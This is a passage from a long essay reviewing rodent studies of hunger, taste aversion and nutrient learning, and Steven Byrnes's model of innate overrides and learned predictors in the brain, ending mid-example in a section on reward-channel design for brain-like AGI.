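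In *AgRP neurons trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking* (2021), mice that had lost most of their AgRP neurons soon after birth did badly on tasks that required remembering where food was, but they learned normally in a water maze and in fear conditioning. This would fit a teaching role for the neurons, although mice with less interest in food might do badly even if they remembered where it was.

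The link from AgRP activity to eating is probably innate, since it works without training. Hormones can also activate the neurons without training, but a tone can silence them only after the animal has learned that the tone predicts food.

### Forecasting an empty cage

Learned forecasts can also increase hunger. In *A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance*, Walker, Lowenstein and colleagues (2025) recorded mouse AgRP neurons continuously for almost a day. When they removed the food at nightfall, just as mice normally begin to eat most, AgRP activity rose within an hour, before blood levels of the hormones ghrelin, insulin and leptin had changed significantly.

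The early rise came from neurons in the paraventricular hypothalamus that express the gene *Sim2*. These cells excite AgRP neurons directly. Their activity fell within seconds when a fasted mouse saw food and rose within an hour when food was removed. Silencing them delayed the rise in AgRP activity by almost two hours. When experimenters removed food three or six hours before dark, activity in both groups of neurons still peaked early in the night, so the absence of food seems to matter most when a mouse wants to eat.

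To find out when the mice noticed that food was gone, the team trained them to get every pellet by poking their noses into a feeder. During a fast, the mice first poked vigorously and then gradually gave up. Each unrewarded poke increased AgRP activity. The *Sim2* cells also responded after unrewarded pokes at first, but over the night their response shifted to before the poke. This resembles the shift of a dopamine response from a reward to the cue that predicts it. Walker and colleagues suggest that the earlier response reflects a prediction that no food will come.

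The *Sim2* cells form a genetically distinct group with a characteristic target, so much of their wiring is probably innate. But their triggers are partly learned, because poking a feeder means nothing to a mouse that has never used one. A signal that looks like a measurement of the body therefore includes a learned prediction. The equation for total reward would still work if $D$ included such predictions, but the animal would then minimise the shortage it expects as well as the one it has. This would be good for its health only if the predictions were fairly accurate.

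Mice seem to depend on this circuit in ordinary life. Those with permanently silenced *Sim2* cells ate less even when food was always available, and the males gained much less weight than controls. But silencing the cells after an overnight fast did not reduce how much the mice ate when food returned, probably because signals from the body were by then enough to sustain hunger.

### Illness half an hour after a drink

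Illness is a harder timing problem because it may begin hours after the meal that caused it. The teaching signal for taste aversion comes largely from *calcitonin gene-related peptide (CGRP) neurons* in the parabrachial nucleus, a brainstem relay for signals from the gut and other organs. Zimmerman and colleagues investigated how this signal could create an aversion to the right flavour so long after an animal had swallowed it.

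The team gave mice sweetened grape Kool-Aid and, 30 minutes later, an injection of lithium chloride to make them ill. For some mice the drink was new, while others had already drunk it on four days without harm. Two days after the injection, only the mice that had been new to the drink avoided it. To find activity that went with learning, the team compared the two groups across the whole brain using FOS, a protein that accumulates in recently active neurons. They did this after drinking, during illness and when the mice met the flavour again. Only a network centred on the amygdala responded more to the new flavour at all three stages.

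Lithium activated the CGRP neurons. When these neurons were activated with light 30 minutes after the drink, without lithium, mice learned to avoid the new flavour but not the familiar one. Stimulating only the fibres that run to the central amygdala was also enough to produce the aversion. Inhibiting those fibres during real illness weakened but did not abolish the aversion, so other targets of the CGRP neurons must contribute.

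The team then recorded from individual neurons in the central amygdala. The new flavour activated 34 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent for water and, in another experiment, 17 per cent for a familiar flavour. Almost all of the flavour cells went quiet soon after the mouse stopped drinking, so they did not bridge the delay by staying active until the illness began. When light made the CGRP neurons fire half an hour later, the flavour cells became active again with each burst. Cells that had responded to water hardly reacted. The mouse was in a different chamber by then, so its surroundings could not have reminded it of the drink. Lithium had the same effect, unless the experimenters had destroyed the CGRP neurons beforehand.

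This suggests how the brain could learn without a synaptic flag that lasts for hours. In the amygdala, the late teaching signal seems to bring back the context signal, so the two occur together. Something must still mark the right cells until then. New flavours, but not familiar ones, increased the activity of an enzyme called protein kinase A in the central amygdala. The increase lasted only tens of seconds, much too short to bridge the delay by itself, but the enzyme can start changes in gene activity that might make a cell easier to reactivate later.

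The reactivated cells that responded most strongly to the CGRP neurons also responded more strongly to the flavour when the mouse tasted it again, as a memory would require. If no illness followed the drink, the amygdala's response to the flavour weakened as the flavour became familiar. That fits Kalat and Rozin's idea that rats gradually learn that a new food is safe.

The evidence that reactivation causes the learning is still indirect. Destroying the CGRP neurons removes most of the sickness signal as well as the reactivation, so it cannot separate their effects. A better test would silence only the flavour cells while the sickness signal arrives, leaving that signal intact. The recordings compared one new flavour with water, so Zimmerman and colleagues leave open how well the mechanism could pick out one flavour if an animal had recently tasted several.

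The route from the gut through the CGRP neurons to the amygdala appears to be ready before a mouse has ever been poisoned, while experience determines which flavours count as new. The researchers describe the reactivation of recent flavours as a "built-in" assumption about what causes illness. However, their mice were adults, and in Domjan's experiments one-day-old rats associated a taste with illness only when the illness followed immediately. The ability to link a taste to later illness may therefore develop after birth.

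### Two kinds of CGRP neuron

The simplest reading of these results is that the CGRP neurons supply the teaching signal and other cells signal the flavour. Jarvie, Ravi and colleagues (2025), in *Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety*, found that some CGRP neurons are active during the drink itself. When they imaged single cells in hungry mice licking a liquid food, about 23 per cent of the neurons became active within seconds of the first lick and quietened when licking stopped. Sugar, fat, a calorie-free sweetener and mildly salty water all had this effect, whereas licking an empty bottle activated fewer than 3 per cent.

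Lithium activated 43 per cent of the CGRP neurons, but only 4 per cent responded to both lithium and the liquid food. The overlap was equally small when a fungal toxin that causes nausea replaced lithium. The neurons that respond to food and those that respond to these toxins lie side by side and share the gene that researchers had used to identify them.

To test whether the CGRP neurons' activity during drinking matters, the team silenced them only while mice drank a sweet solution, then injected lithium with the laser off. The mice did not develop an aversion, even though the neurons could still respond to the illness. These mice had drunk as much of the solution on the first day as the control mice, so silencing had not reduced their exposure to the taste. Silencing these neurons can also interfere with recalling an aversion, but the first choice test took place with the laser off, so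 impaired recall can't explain the result.

Jarvie and colleagues suggest that the activity during drinking may mark the amygdala cells that a later illness can reactivate. This does not explain why new flavours are special, since the neurons also responded to foods the mice had consumed many times. In the experiments with artificial CGRP stimulation, the laser presumably activated both groups of neurons, so part of its effect on the flavour cells could have come from those that normally fire during drinking. But lithium, which acts mainly on the illness group, also reactivated the flavour cells.

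Earlier work had suggested that CGRP neurons also make an animal stop eating when it is full. Jarvie and colleagues found no sign of this in hungry or well-fed mice. Silencing the neurons did not change the size or number of meals, although it did make the same mice drink more of a bitter solution. The inputs to both groups may well be innate, since the CGRP neurons receive signals from the mouth, throat and gut. But a shared gene is not enough to show that cells carry the same signal.

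### Learning which flavours contain energy

Animals also learn to prefer flavours that come with nutrients. In the terms of the 2014 theory, $\hat{K}$ is then a learned predictor that a signal from the gut could correct. In *A lateralized pathway for associating nutrients with flavors*, Grove, Hakimi and colleagues (2025) looked for that signal. Mice drank two calorie-free solutions with different flavours. A tube delivered glucose to the stomach with each lick of one solution and water with each lick of the other. Over six days, the mice's preference for the glucose-paired flavour rose from 35 to 81 per cent.

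When the experimenters silenced dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area during training, the preference rose only from 48 to 53 per cent. Mice with these neurons silenced still learned normally to avoid a flavour that preceded illness caused by lithium. The brain therefore uses at least partly separate teaching signals for nourishment and illness, much as the fruit fly does for sugar and shock.

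Nutrients triggered dopamine release in the front part of the *basolateral amygdala*, next to the central amygdala, starting about 48 seconds after they reached the stomach. They triggered none in the parts of the striatum that the team measured, where most theories of dopamine place its teaching role. Unexpectedly, the response was more than three times as large on the left side of the brain as on the right. The team also reanalysed brain scans of people who had drunk a milkshake and found dopamine release in the same part of the left amygdala.

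Grove and colleagues also replaced the nutrients with light, which they used to stimulate dopamine fibres in the front of the basolateral amygdala. They did this 20 seconds after mice licked a calorie-free flavour, to imitate the delay from the gut, and the mice came to prefer that flavour. Stimulating dopamine fibres in four other regions did not produce a preference. Mice would not work for stimulation of the effective region when no flavour came with it, so this dopamine doesn't act as a general reward. Many neurons in that region respond both to sweet tastes and to nutrients in the gut, and silencing those with D1 dopamine receptors during training prevented the learning.

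Earlier researchers had found that animals learn to lick a flavoured solution for nutrients delivered to the stomach, but not to press a lever for them. The gut's nutrient signal, like illness in Garcia and Koelling's rats, seems to train only certain predictors. This may help explain why water in the stomach did not teach thirsty birds to peck a key, although water and sugar may act through different circuits.

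Sugar triggers the nutrient signal through SGLT1, a protein that carries glucose across the wall of the intestine. Glucose released dopamine in the amygdala, but fructose, which SGLT1 does not carry, did not. A drug that blocks SGLT1 also blocked the response to glucose. A glucose-like molecule that the body cannot use for energy released dopamine too, so the innate trigger is the activation of a sensor rather than the energy an animal gains. A substance could therefore trigger this signal in the gut without providing energy, just as saccharin tastes sweet without providing energy.

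Learning from nutrients also works only over much shorter delays than learning from illness. In pilot experiments, mice did not learn to prefer a flavour if the infusion came separately from it. Sugar begins to reach the intestine during a meal, so in nature this learning may rarely need to bridge a long gap.

### How hunger changes the dopamine signal

Schultz and his colleagues had worried that an animal guided only by a general reward signal might approach food when it was thirsty. Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025), in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, tested how the brain avoids this. They trained mice with two tones. One meant that poking the port on one side would deliver food, and the other meant that poking the port on the other side would deliver water. The food tone produced a larger dopamine response than the water tone after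 a night without food, and a smaller one after a night without water.

Most of the dopamine neurons that the team imaged responded to both tones (72 per cent in hungry mice and 62 per cent in thirsty mice), so these differences did not come from separate sets of neurons. If hunger simply made dopamine neurons more excitable, it should have increased their responses to both tones. Hunger or thirst must therefore affect the signals that reach the neurons. AgRP neurons can produce this effect. Activating them in well-fed mice more than doubled the average response to the food tone but did not increase the response to the water tone.

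In *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026) measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens while they activated AgRP neurons. Activation did not raise the average dopamine level without food, but it made the dopamine response much larger when food appeared. Silencing the neurons in hungry mice made the response smaller. The researchers think this resolves the dispute between the 2015 and 2016 studies, because hunger could be unpleasant in itself and still make food more rewarding. Their recordings support the claim about reward, but a steady dopamine level does not prove that mice find hunger unpleasant.

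AgRP neurons have no direct connection to these dopamine neurons. Bacharach and colleagues stimulated six pathways, and the one to the paraventricular hypothalamus had the largest effect on dopamine. There, AgRP neurons release neuropeptide Y, which inhibits cells that have a receptor for it. These are probably not the *Sim2* cells that forecast an empty cage, because Walker and colleagues found that AgRP activity did not affect those. Downstream, dopamine neurons received about half as many small inhibitory signals as in control mice.

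AgRP activity reduced the dopamine response to cocaine, even though less inhibition should make a neuron respond more strongly to everything. Bacharach and colleagues consider two explanations. AgRP neurons might affect a special group of dopamine neurons for food, or they might change the sensory information that reaches dopamine neurons in general. The single-cell recordings by Mamaligas and colleagues fit the second explanation better, since most of the neurons they imaged responded to cues for both food and water.

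The larger dopamine response has an immediate effect on eating. When the experimenters silenced dopamine neurons for the first five minutes after food appeared, mice with active AgRP neurons ate less over the next half-hour. Silencing them between the tenth and fifteenth minutes made no difference. When the experimenters instead silenced the neurons each time a mouse approached the food, the mouse approached as often as before but ate less. Neither study tested whether the larger response also makes an animal learn faster. Temporal-difference learning predicts that it should, because a larger reward produces a larger prediction error.

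Hunger amplified the dopamine response to familiar food more than to new food. When mice with active AgRP neurons first encountered chocolate-flavoured pellets, their dopamine response was modest, but it was much larger once they had experience of the pellets. Pavlov's milk-fed puppies likewise did not salivate at the sight of bread until they had eaten it. The path from AgRP neurons to the dopamine system may be innate, but the sight or smell of a particular food seems to acquire much of its effect on that system through eating. These mice had eaten ordinary chow all their lives, so the experiment cannot show how hunger would affect the dopamine response to an animal's first meal.

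## Byrnes's model of overrides and learned predictors, 2022 to 2026

Taste aversion, the learned blink and the pull of a tone that signals food all involve a largely innate signal and a circuit that learns to anticipate it, but different laboratories study them and explain them with different theories. Steven Byrnes thinks most of them follow one design that the brain repeats many times. He described this model in 2022 in a series of online essays on brain-like AGI and has since revised it several times, most recently in June 2026. In 2024 he reassigned parts of the model to different brain regions, after deciding that he had been "really confused" about the anatomy.

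### Two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain by whether a region *learns from scratch*, a criterion he explains in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised January 2026). A region learns from scratch if its outputs are no more useful to the animal than chance until experience has changed its connections. He thinks this is true of the whole Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and cerebellum and makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain. (He first estimated 96 per cent, but later removed the thalamus and pallidum from the subsystem.) The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which are useful from birth.

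A region that learns from scratch can still have a lot of innate structure. The genome can specify its learning rules, its large-scale wiring and how fast each part learns. The Steering Subsystem can also change with experience. A mouse that keeps winning fights becomes more aggressive because of a lasting change in its hypothalamus. Byrnes compares this to a program that keeps a count, because a single number changes and the circuit does not learn to recognise anything new. The young mice that fled from looming discs more often after a session of seeing them may be a similar case.

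The division alone does not explain how thinking about debt can make a person's heart race. The genome cannot wire a response to the concept of debt, for the same reason that it cannot wire patterns in a mouse's visual cortex to its legs. The essay in Asterisk gives the example of feeling ashamed after a mistake in front of an admired scientist, and relates it to what Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem. Byrnes's solution is a set of learned predictors that he calls *Thought Assessors*. Each one learns to predict the upcoming value of one signal in the Steering Subsystem from current activity in the cortex.

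Byrnes believes that all human desires, including those for friendship and justice, ultimately come from the Steering Subsystem. One of his arguments in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) is that MuZero, a program that learned to play board games and video games, would make random moves forever if its reward were always zero. That is a good reason to think a learner needs some source of reward, but it does not show that the hypothalamus supplies the reward for justice. Byrnes also points out that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability, and he expects the same in humans.

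### The enzyme circuit

A *short-term predictor* learns to output what its teaching signal will be a fraction of a second later, as in the golf example. Byrnes turns it into a *long-term predictor* by letting its output help determine its own teaching signal. He illustrates this with an imaginary circuit for digestive enzymes.

The circuit has a short-term predictor, a switch with two positions, and a hardwired controller that sets the switch. Whatever signal leaves the switch goes to the cells that make the enzymes, and also returns to the predictor as its teaching signal. The controller follows three rules:

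- Normally the switch is in *defer-to-predictor mode* and passes on the predictor's guess.
- If the animal is eating and lacks enzymes, the switch goes into *override mode* and orders more, whatever the predictor's output is.
- If the circuit has been ordering enzymes for a long time and no food has come, the switch goes into override mode and stops production.

Suppose the predictor looks one step of 0.3 seconds ahead. Let $P(c_t)$ be its output in context $c_t$, and let $R$ be the signal that the controller imposes during an override. With a learning rate $\alpha$, the output for that context changes by

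$$\Delta P(c_t) = \alpha\,\big[S_{t+1} - P(c_t)\big]$$

where $S_{t+1}$ is the signal that leaves the switch one step later.

| Mode at the next step | Signal leaving the switch | Error | What the predictor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | $R$ | $R - P(c_t)$ | To output $R$ just before the override |
| Defer-to-predictor | $P(c_{t+1})$ | $P(c_{t+1}) - P(c_t)$ | To output now what it will output next |

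During an override, the predictor learns by ordinary supervised learning. The rest of the time, it uses temporal-difference learning without a reward or a discount factor. While the context stays the same, the output does too, so the error is zero and the predictor learns nothing. When the context changes, the new output serves as the target for the old one, which makes sense because the new output usually rests on more information.

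These two kinds of learning make the predictor forecast the next override, however far away it is. Once learning has settled, the average error in each context must be zero. If $q$ is the chance that the next step brings an override, then

$$P(c_t) = q\,E[R] + (1-q)\,E[P(c_{t+1})]$$

where $E$ means the average over what might happen next. The same equation applies to $P(c_{t+1})$, so it can replace that term, and then to $P(c_{t+2})$, and so on. Each possible future ends at its first override, and only the value of $R$ at that override remains:

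$$P(c_t) = E[R \text{ at the next override}]$$

If overrides are always 0 or 10, and a 10 is a hundred times as likely as a 0 to come next, the predictor's output will be about 9.9. The body makes almost all the enzymes before the meal and the last few when food enters the mouth. The proof holds only if an override eventually comes, because without one, any constant output would satisfy the equation.

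The rule that stops enzyme production matters because, without discounting, a dinner six hours away counts as much as one a minute away, so a person might produce enzymes all afternoon. Orders to stop correct this by reducing the afternoon's output.

One reader thought this undermined the claim about forecasting, because someone who correctly makes few enzymes in the afternoon should rarely receive an order to stop. The next override would then almost certainly be a high one at dinner, making the low output a bad forecast. Byrnes replied with an example. Suppose that at an output of 2, overproduction is so common that 90 per cent of the next overrides are 0 and the rest are 10. Their average is 1, so the output falls. At an output of 1.7, 83 per cent are 0 and 17 per cent are 10, so the average is also 1.7 and the output stays there.

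So the predictor settles where the two kinds of correction balance. Byrnes conceded that this differs from predicting an event one can't influence. His reply also assumes that even a low output sometimes leads to an order to stop. The balance point depends on how readily the controller intervenes in each direction, so it may not be the best level for digestion.

### Ten minutes before lunch

Temporal-difference learning is known to be slow over long delays. Suppose someone boards a bus ten minutes before lunch, which is 2,000 steps at 0.3 seconds each. If every moment of the journey has its own context signal, plain one-step learning moves the prediction back by one step per meal, as it did with the tone, light and click. The predictor would not respond at the start of the journey until the 2,000th lunch, about five and a half years later. Synaptic flags that lasted two seconds would move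 the prediction back two seconds per meal, so learning would still take 300 lunches.

Byrnes's solution is a context signal that lasts, such as the thought "I'm getting lunch", which is active when the person boards the bus and still active at the first bite. Suppose this thought is the only input that matters, an override of 1 comes at the first bite, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. During the journey the context stays the same, so there is no error. At the first bite of the first lunch, the output rises from 0 to 0.5. It is 0.75 after the second lunch and 0.875 after the third. The same synapses produce the output at every moment of the journey, so on the fourth trip it is 0.875 from the start.

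This explanation depends on a lasting thought. The cortex must already have a concept of getting lunch and keep it active for ten minutes, and the model does not explain how. The model implies that if animals use lasting signals, dopamine recordings should show the response jumping from the reward to the cue, without passing gradually through the moments in between. Byrnes recalls one report of a gradual shift, but thinks it is rare. The model also does not explain Burke and colleagues' finding that mice need fewer pairings when the trials are further apart.

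### Fear at the top of a ladder

Byrnes finds a possible real-life example of his circuit in *Feeling Great*, a book by the psychiatrist David Burns. In high school, Burns wanted to join a stage crew but was afraid of heights. His drama teacher had him climb a 12-foot ladder with nothing nearby to hold, and told him to stand at the top until the fear went away. Burns was terrified for about 15 minutes, and then the fear suddenly vanished. From then on he loved climbing ladders.

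In the model, the view from the ladder is a context in which Burns's predictors signal fear. While the switch defers to them, their own output serves as their teaching signal, so there is no error and the fear continues. Eventually a hardwired circuit overrides them, because the body can't sustain a state that uses so much energy while nothing is happening. His heart slows while the predictors are still signaling fear, and they learn from this error.

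The Rescorla–Wagner rule instead predicts that the fear fades from the beginning, and fastest at first, because every moment at the top without a fall counts as a missing US. In Byrnes's model, an uneventful minute provides no teaching signal. Researchers could compare the two by measuring heart rate throughout such a session. Byrnes also thinks that a few seconds of calm at the top matter, and he would be less confident of a cure if Burns had left the ladder the moment he felt better.

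Burns's story fits the model well, but it is one man's memory of one event. It also describes an unusually successful case, since extinguished fears often return after a break or in a different place. They should not return if the override simply corrected the old predictor. The model could explain their return only if the predictor learned "safe on this ladder, with this teacher" as a separate context.

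### Valence

The most important signal in the model is *valence*, which indicates how good the current thought or plan is, all things considered. The person continues with the thought and the actions that go with it if valence is positive, and turns to something else if it is negative. A long-term predictor in the striatum supplies a valence guess, and the Steering Subsystem either passes it on or overrides it.

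Byrnes gives the example of going upstairs to fetch a sweater. Once the sweater is on, innate circuits that respond to warmth and touch produce a positive override. Nothing pleasant happens during the 30-second walk, but the person keeps going because the thought of the sweater produces a positive guess and the Steering Subsystem has no evidence against it.

An override can occur without any event in the outside world. For example, people can laugh in bed at a joke they remember, and because laughing is pleasant, this produces a positive override. In Byrnes's account, the innate laughter circuit receives signals of mild danger and of safety, some of which come from other learned predictors. The circuit and its effect on valence can therefore be innate while many of its triggers are learned.

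The predictor must also avoid learning from abrupt changes in what a person is thinking about. If a phone alarm goes off just as someone doing mathematics homework is about to take a square root, the sudden change in valence has nothing to do with the square root. In the June 2026 version, Byrnes proposes that the brain briefly sets the learning rate to zero at such moments, perhaps through a pause in the firing of certain acetylcholine-releasing interneurons in the striatum.

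In textbook reinforcement learning, by contrast, value is the discounted sum of future rewards:

$$V_{\text{textbook}} = E[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots], \qquad V_{\text{Byrnes}} = E[R \text{ at the next override}]$$

The difference comes from Byrnes's switch, which replaces the prediction with the override, whereas a textbook circuit adds the reward to the prediction of what follows. In a game of Go with a single reward at the end, the two values are the same if there is no discounting. They differ when rewards come one after another. If a stubbed toe counts as −1 for every second it hurts, the undiscounted sum is −20 for 20 seconds of pain and −40 for 40 seconds, but the next override is −1 in both cases. Byrnes prefers his version because people don't remember the longer pain as twice as bad. He thinks that probably neither version is exactly right, and notes that each can imitate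 the other if the reward can depend on the prediction.

Meals are harder to explain with this version. In Keramati and Gutkin's drive theory, an animal four units short of its set point gets rewards of 7, 5, 3 and 1 from four pellets eaten in a row. The textbook value of the meal is the undiscounted sum, 16. If each pellet causes a separate override, the next-override value is 7, the same as for a single pellet. A preference for the larger meal would then need another source, such as a stronger first override when there is more food. Keramati and Gutkin's proof that seeking reward keeps the body near its set points also depends on adding the rewards, so it does not apply to Byrnes's version.

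Looking only as far as the next override might also make people short-sighted. Byrnes imagines a tasty jelly bean that will cause a monster to bite off the eater's arm the next day. The next override after eating it would be pleasant. He thinks people would still refuse it, because they would think about tomorrow while deciding, and that thought has negative valence. This explanation is plausible for humans, but it again relies on the cortex to bring the distant outcome into the present context.

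The dopamine experiments test the model more directly. In Byrnes's simple circuit, a constant prediction produces no error. But when Campbell and colleagues steadily stimulated D1 neurons in mice, dopamine settled slightly below its baseline, as expected if the brain discounts the future. Byrnes lists discounting among the details he left out, and this result suggests that the valence circuit needs it.

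### A bank of predictors

Byrnes proposes that, besides valence, the brain has dozens to hundreds of long-term predictors operating in parallel, for things such as goosebumps, freezing and the release of the stress hormone cortisol. The genome determines which predictors exist (there is one for goosebumps but none for debt), and experience determines what activates them.

Byrnes places the learned predictors in a broadly defined striatum that includes part of the amygdala. Most of this tissue produces the valence guess. The smaller "visceral" predictors occupy parts of the amygdala, the lateral septum and the outer part of the nucleus accumbens. Each sends its output to a particular target in the hypothalamus or brainstem and receives its own teaching signal back, usually through dopamine neurons. Separate teaching signals might explain why people can move a thumb at will but can't salivate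 or dilate their pupils the same way. Reward for success in general would train thumb movements but not directly train salivation.

Byrnes says that he doesn't have "super-solid evidence either way" for this anatomy. He cites a 2023 study by Lischinsky and colleagues, which found that two small groups of amygdala neurons with different embryonic origins respond in different situations and connect to different cells. He also mentions dopamine neurons that fire at unpleasant events and reach five regions, four of which contain visceral predictors on his map. If a shock makes a mouse freeze, a burst from these neurons could train the freezing predictor to become active earlier next time. He withdrew another piece of evidence, about the variety of dopamine responses, after the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw persuaded him that it had a different explanation.

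The Asterisk essay also cites a 2023 survey of the mouse brain, which found a disproportionate number of its cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the proposal, since many specialised innate circuits would need many cell types, but the survey cannot show that any of them teaches a predictor. Evidence from songbirds matches the proposal more closely. Some of their dopamine neurons respond when a young bird's note is closer to its tutor's song than usual, or further from it, and these error signals weaken when the bird sings to a mate. The bird has to learn the tutor's song first, so the teaching signal depends partly on a learned standard. The essay calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

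The experiments on food and illness support separate teaching signals, but not a general role for dopamine. Taste aversions depend on the central amygdala, where Byrnes would expect a visceral predictor. But the teaching signal for these aversions comes largely from CGRP neurons, and Grove and colleagues' mice still learned them when dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area were silenced. Other dopamine neurons could still be involved. A stronger test of the proposal would follow one small group of amygdala neurons in many animals. If the proposal is right, the group should have the same target and returning signal in every animal, but the cues that activate it should depend on each animal's experience.

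### 300,000 predictors in the cerebellum

Byrnes thinks the cerebellum contains only short-term predictors, about 300,000 of them. He gets this number by dividing the roughly 15 million Purkinje cells in a human brain by 50, the approximate number that share one teaching signal and one combined output. The figure of 50 comes from mice, so the total is a guess.

Each predictor learns to send a copy of one signal slightly before the original arrives. If an output neuron in the cortex is about to fire, or a nerve is about to signal the position of a limb, the cerebellum sends that signal first. Byrnes describes this as a delay line with a negative delay. The "accelerator" for the cortex's commands is one case, and the Smith predictor of Miall and colleagues closely resembles another. Like the Smith predictor, the scheme needs no circuit to decide what counts as a motor error. A critic of Smith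 predictors noted that synaptic flags in the cerebellum might last only 200 milliseconds. Byrnes replies that this is long enough for a signal to arrive from the toes.

Some recordings from climbing fibres are hard to reconcile with this simple proposal. Kimpo and colleagues found that climbing-fibre spikes led to learning in only one of two kinds of eye-movement training, whereas a predictor that always copied its teaching signal should have learned from them in both. Some climbing fibres also fire at any surprising reward, which is hard to describe as a signal to be copied. Byrnes says little else in his theory depends on the cerebellum, since people can live independently and hold a job without one.

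### Could the loop oscillate?

Byrnes worked through the long-term predictor in his head and has not simulated it. He is optimistic that it would behave roughly as he describes, at least with suitable settings. One reader doubted this because the predictor learns from its own output. In defer-to-predictor mode, the error is zero whenever

$$P(t + 0.3\text{ s}) = P(t)$$

A constant output satisfies this equation, but so does any wave that repeats every 0.3 seconds. Learning would not remove such a wave. The reader suggested that epileptic seizures might be a failure of this kind.

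Byrnes agreed that the wave would have no error, but did not think the circuit would produce such a wave, because the predictor must give the same output whenever its context and synapses are unchanged. The reader answered that neurons can fire rhythmically even when their input is constant. Making the synapses change slowly might keep the loop stable, but if overrides took up only one second a week, a slow learner would hardly learn anything.

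Byrnes thinks overrides usually last longer than that, and that the hippocampus can replay important events for more practice. He also distinguishes how fast a predictor learns from how fast it responds. A predictor that takes a thousand blows to learn can still trigger a flinch as soon as the next ball comes. Epilepsy has many causes and often begins in regions that, in his view, do not make this kind of prediction.

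His reply works for a predictor that has no memory and whose context is constant. Real context signals come from all over the brain, and Byrnes says that if one region connects to another, the second probably connects back. The predictor's recent output could therefore return as part of its context and keep a rhythm going. The objection shows that learning alone would not stop an oscillation, but it doesn't show that one would start. A simulation with realistic delays could help settle that.

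### How much does the cortex learn from scratch?

Few neuroscientists have asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch, and Byrnes is unsure how many would agree with him. The view is not new. *The Neural Basis of Cognitive Development* (1997) argued that the developing cortex is largely free of subject-specific structure, and that the problems it encounters shape what it represents. Anthony Zador, however, argued in a 2019 paper that the genome encodes most animal behaviour. According to the paper's abstract, quoted in SelfAwarePatterns' *Machine learning and the need for innate foundations* (2019), animals are born with "highly structured brain connectivity". Byrnes objects that Zador treats the brain as a whole. Both could be right if the innate behaviour comes from the brainstem and hypothalamus.

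The behaviour of newborns gives Byrnes some support. He cites a 2023 paper in which Blumberg and Adolph argue that the human cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. If so, a newborn's useful movements must come from outside the cortex. But the cortex could still have innate circuits for perception before it controls the muscles.

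Byrnes also bases an argument on granule cells. The adult human cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, and a genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify each one's connections. If the connections are random on a small scale, circuits that receive signals from these cells can do nothing useful until they learn. Even genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of the Kenyon cells in their mushroom bodies. The argument is good for the cerebellum and the mushroom body, but Byrnes extends it to granule cells in the cortex, where the evidence is weaker.

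In the comments on *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, one reader accepted the argument for the cerebellum and the fly but not for the cortex. The reader noted that neighbouring cells in sensory areas form orderly maps, that their connections to the next layer are not random, and that animals whose eyelids are kept shut still have cortical neurons that respond to lines at particular angles. Byrnes asked whether the animals would have these neurons without retinal waves, the bursts of activity that sweep across the retina before the eyes open. The reader replied that blocking the waves disrupts the visual cortex considerably.

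That exchange brings the two positions closer together. The cortex may learn about edges before birth from waves of activity that the retina produces by itself. But the genome helps determine what those waves are like, so it can influence what the cortex learns without specifying each synapse. Whether to call the result innate or learned is then partly a matter of definition.

Brain scans of babies have not settled the question either. Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy*, combined two sets of scans from 65 infants aged 2.6 to 9.6 months and found responses to faces in the cortex. *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy* reports similar early responses to scenes in babies of 2 to 9 months. These babies could not yet move around by themselves, which rules out learning from their own navigation, but they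 could have learned while being carried around. Byrnes estimates that a three-month-old has had four million waking seconds to learn from.

Other results suggest that these responses take time to develop. In *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains*, electrodes on the scalp picked up a distinct response to faces only after four months of age. In *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, scans of young macaques showed stronger responses to films of faces than to films of scenes, but responses to faces were not stronger than responses to objects until later. The early difference could come from simple features of the films, such as where in the picture things moved.

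Much of this evidence would fit the view that the brain's maps are inborn and its categories are learned. Margaret Livingstone, who studied newborn macaques, holds that view, according to Scientific American's *Born Ready*. Weiler reports in *Bridging nature and nurture* that Kalanit Grill-Spector's group reached a similar conclusion after studying connections in the brains of human infants and finding a mixture of innate structure and flexible learning.

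Byrnes thinks a modest head start for the cortex would change little in his model, because learning would still supply almost all the information in an adult's cortex. This seems right for most concepts, but faces may be an exception. If inborn maps cause every person's face area to develop in almost the same place, the genome could connect that area to a hardwired circuit without information about what any single neuron there will represent. The Steering Subsystem would then have a rough signal for faces that did not depend on a Thought Assessor. It would still need a Thought Assessor for a concept such as debt, which has no such inborn map.

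## Designing a reward channel for brain-like AGI

Byrnes developed his model of the brain to work out what code programmers should write if they built an AGI that works the same way. They would have to design its *reward channel*, which carries a signal for how good the learner's situation, action or thought is. In his 2025 essay *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes explains how much can depend on this small piece of code. AlphaZero, a program that learns board games, gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If someone swapped the signs, the same program would become an expert at losing. Yet he says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what to reward and the rest on how to maximise reward.

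Byrnes doubts that a good upbringing could make up for a bad reward. A brain-like AGI would keep learning after it left its training environment, as children do after they leave home. Eventually it would settle into whatever behaviour its reward favoured in the real world.

### Many narrow predictors

Fruit flies and mice have separate teaching signals for food and harm. Byrnes suggests that an AGI could likewise have many separate predictors, but programmers would choose what they predict, instead of bodily responses such as goosebumps and cortisol. Some would estimate whether the current plan is honest or might hurt someone. Others would estimate progress on a task, such as designing a better solar panel. He also imagines 30,000 predictors, one for each word in the dictionary, that would have no effect on reward but would give programmers a rough idea of what the AGI is thinking about.

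Unlike a single score, separate scores let programmers see why a plan rates highly. But the AGI still has to choose between plans, so something must combine the scores. Suppose plan A scores 0.8 for honesty and 0.5 for usefulness, while plan B scores 0.05 for honesty and 5 for usefulness.

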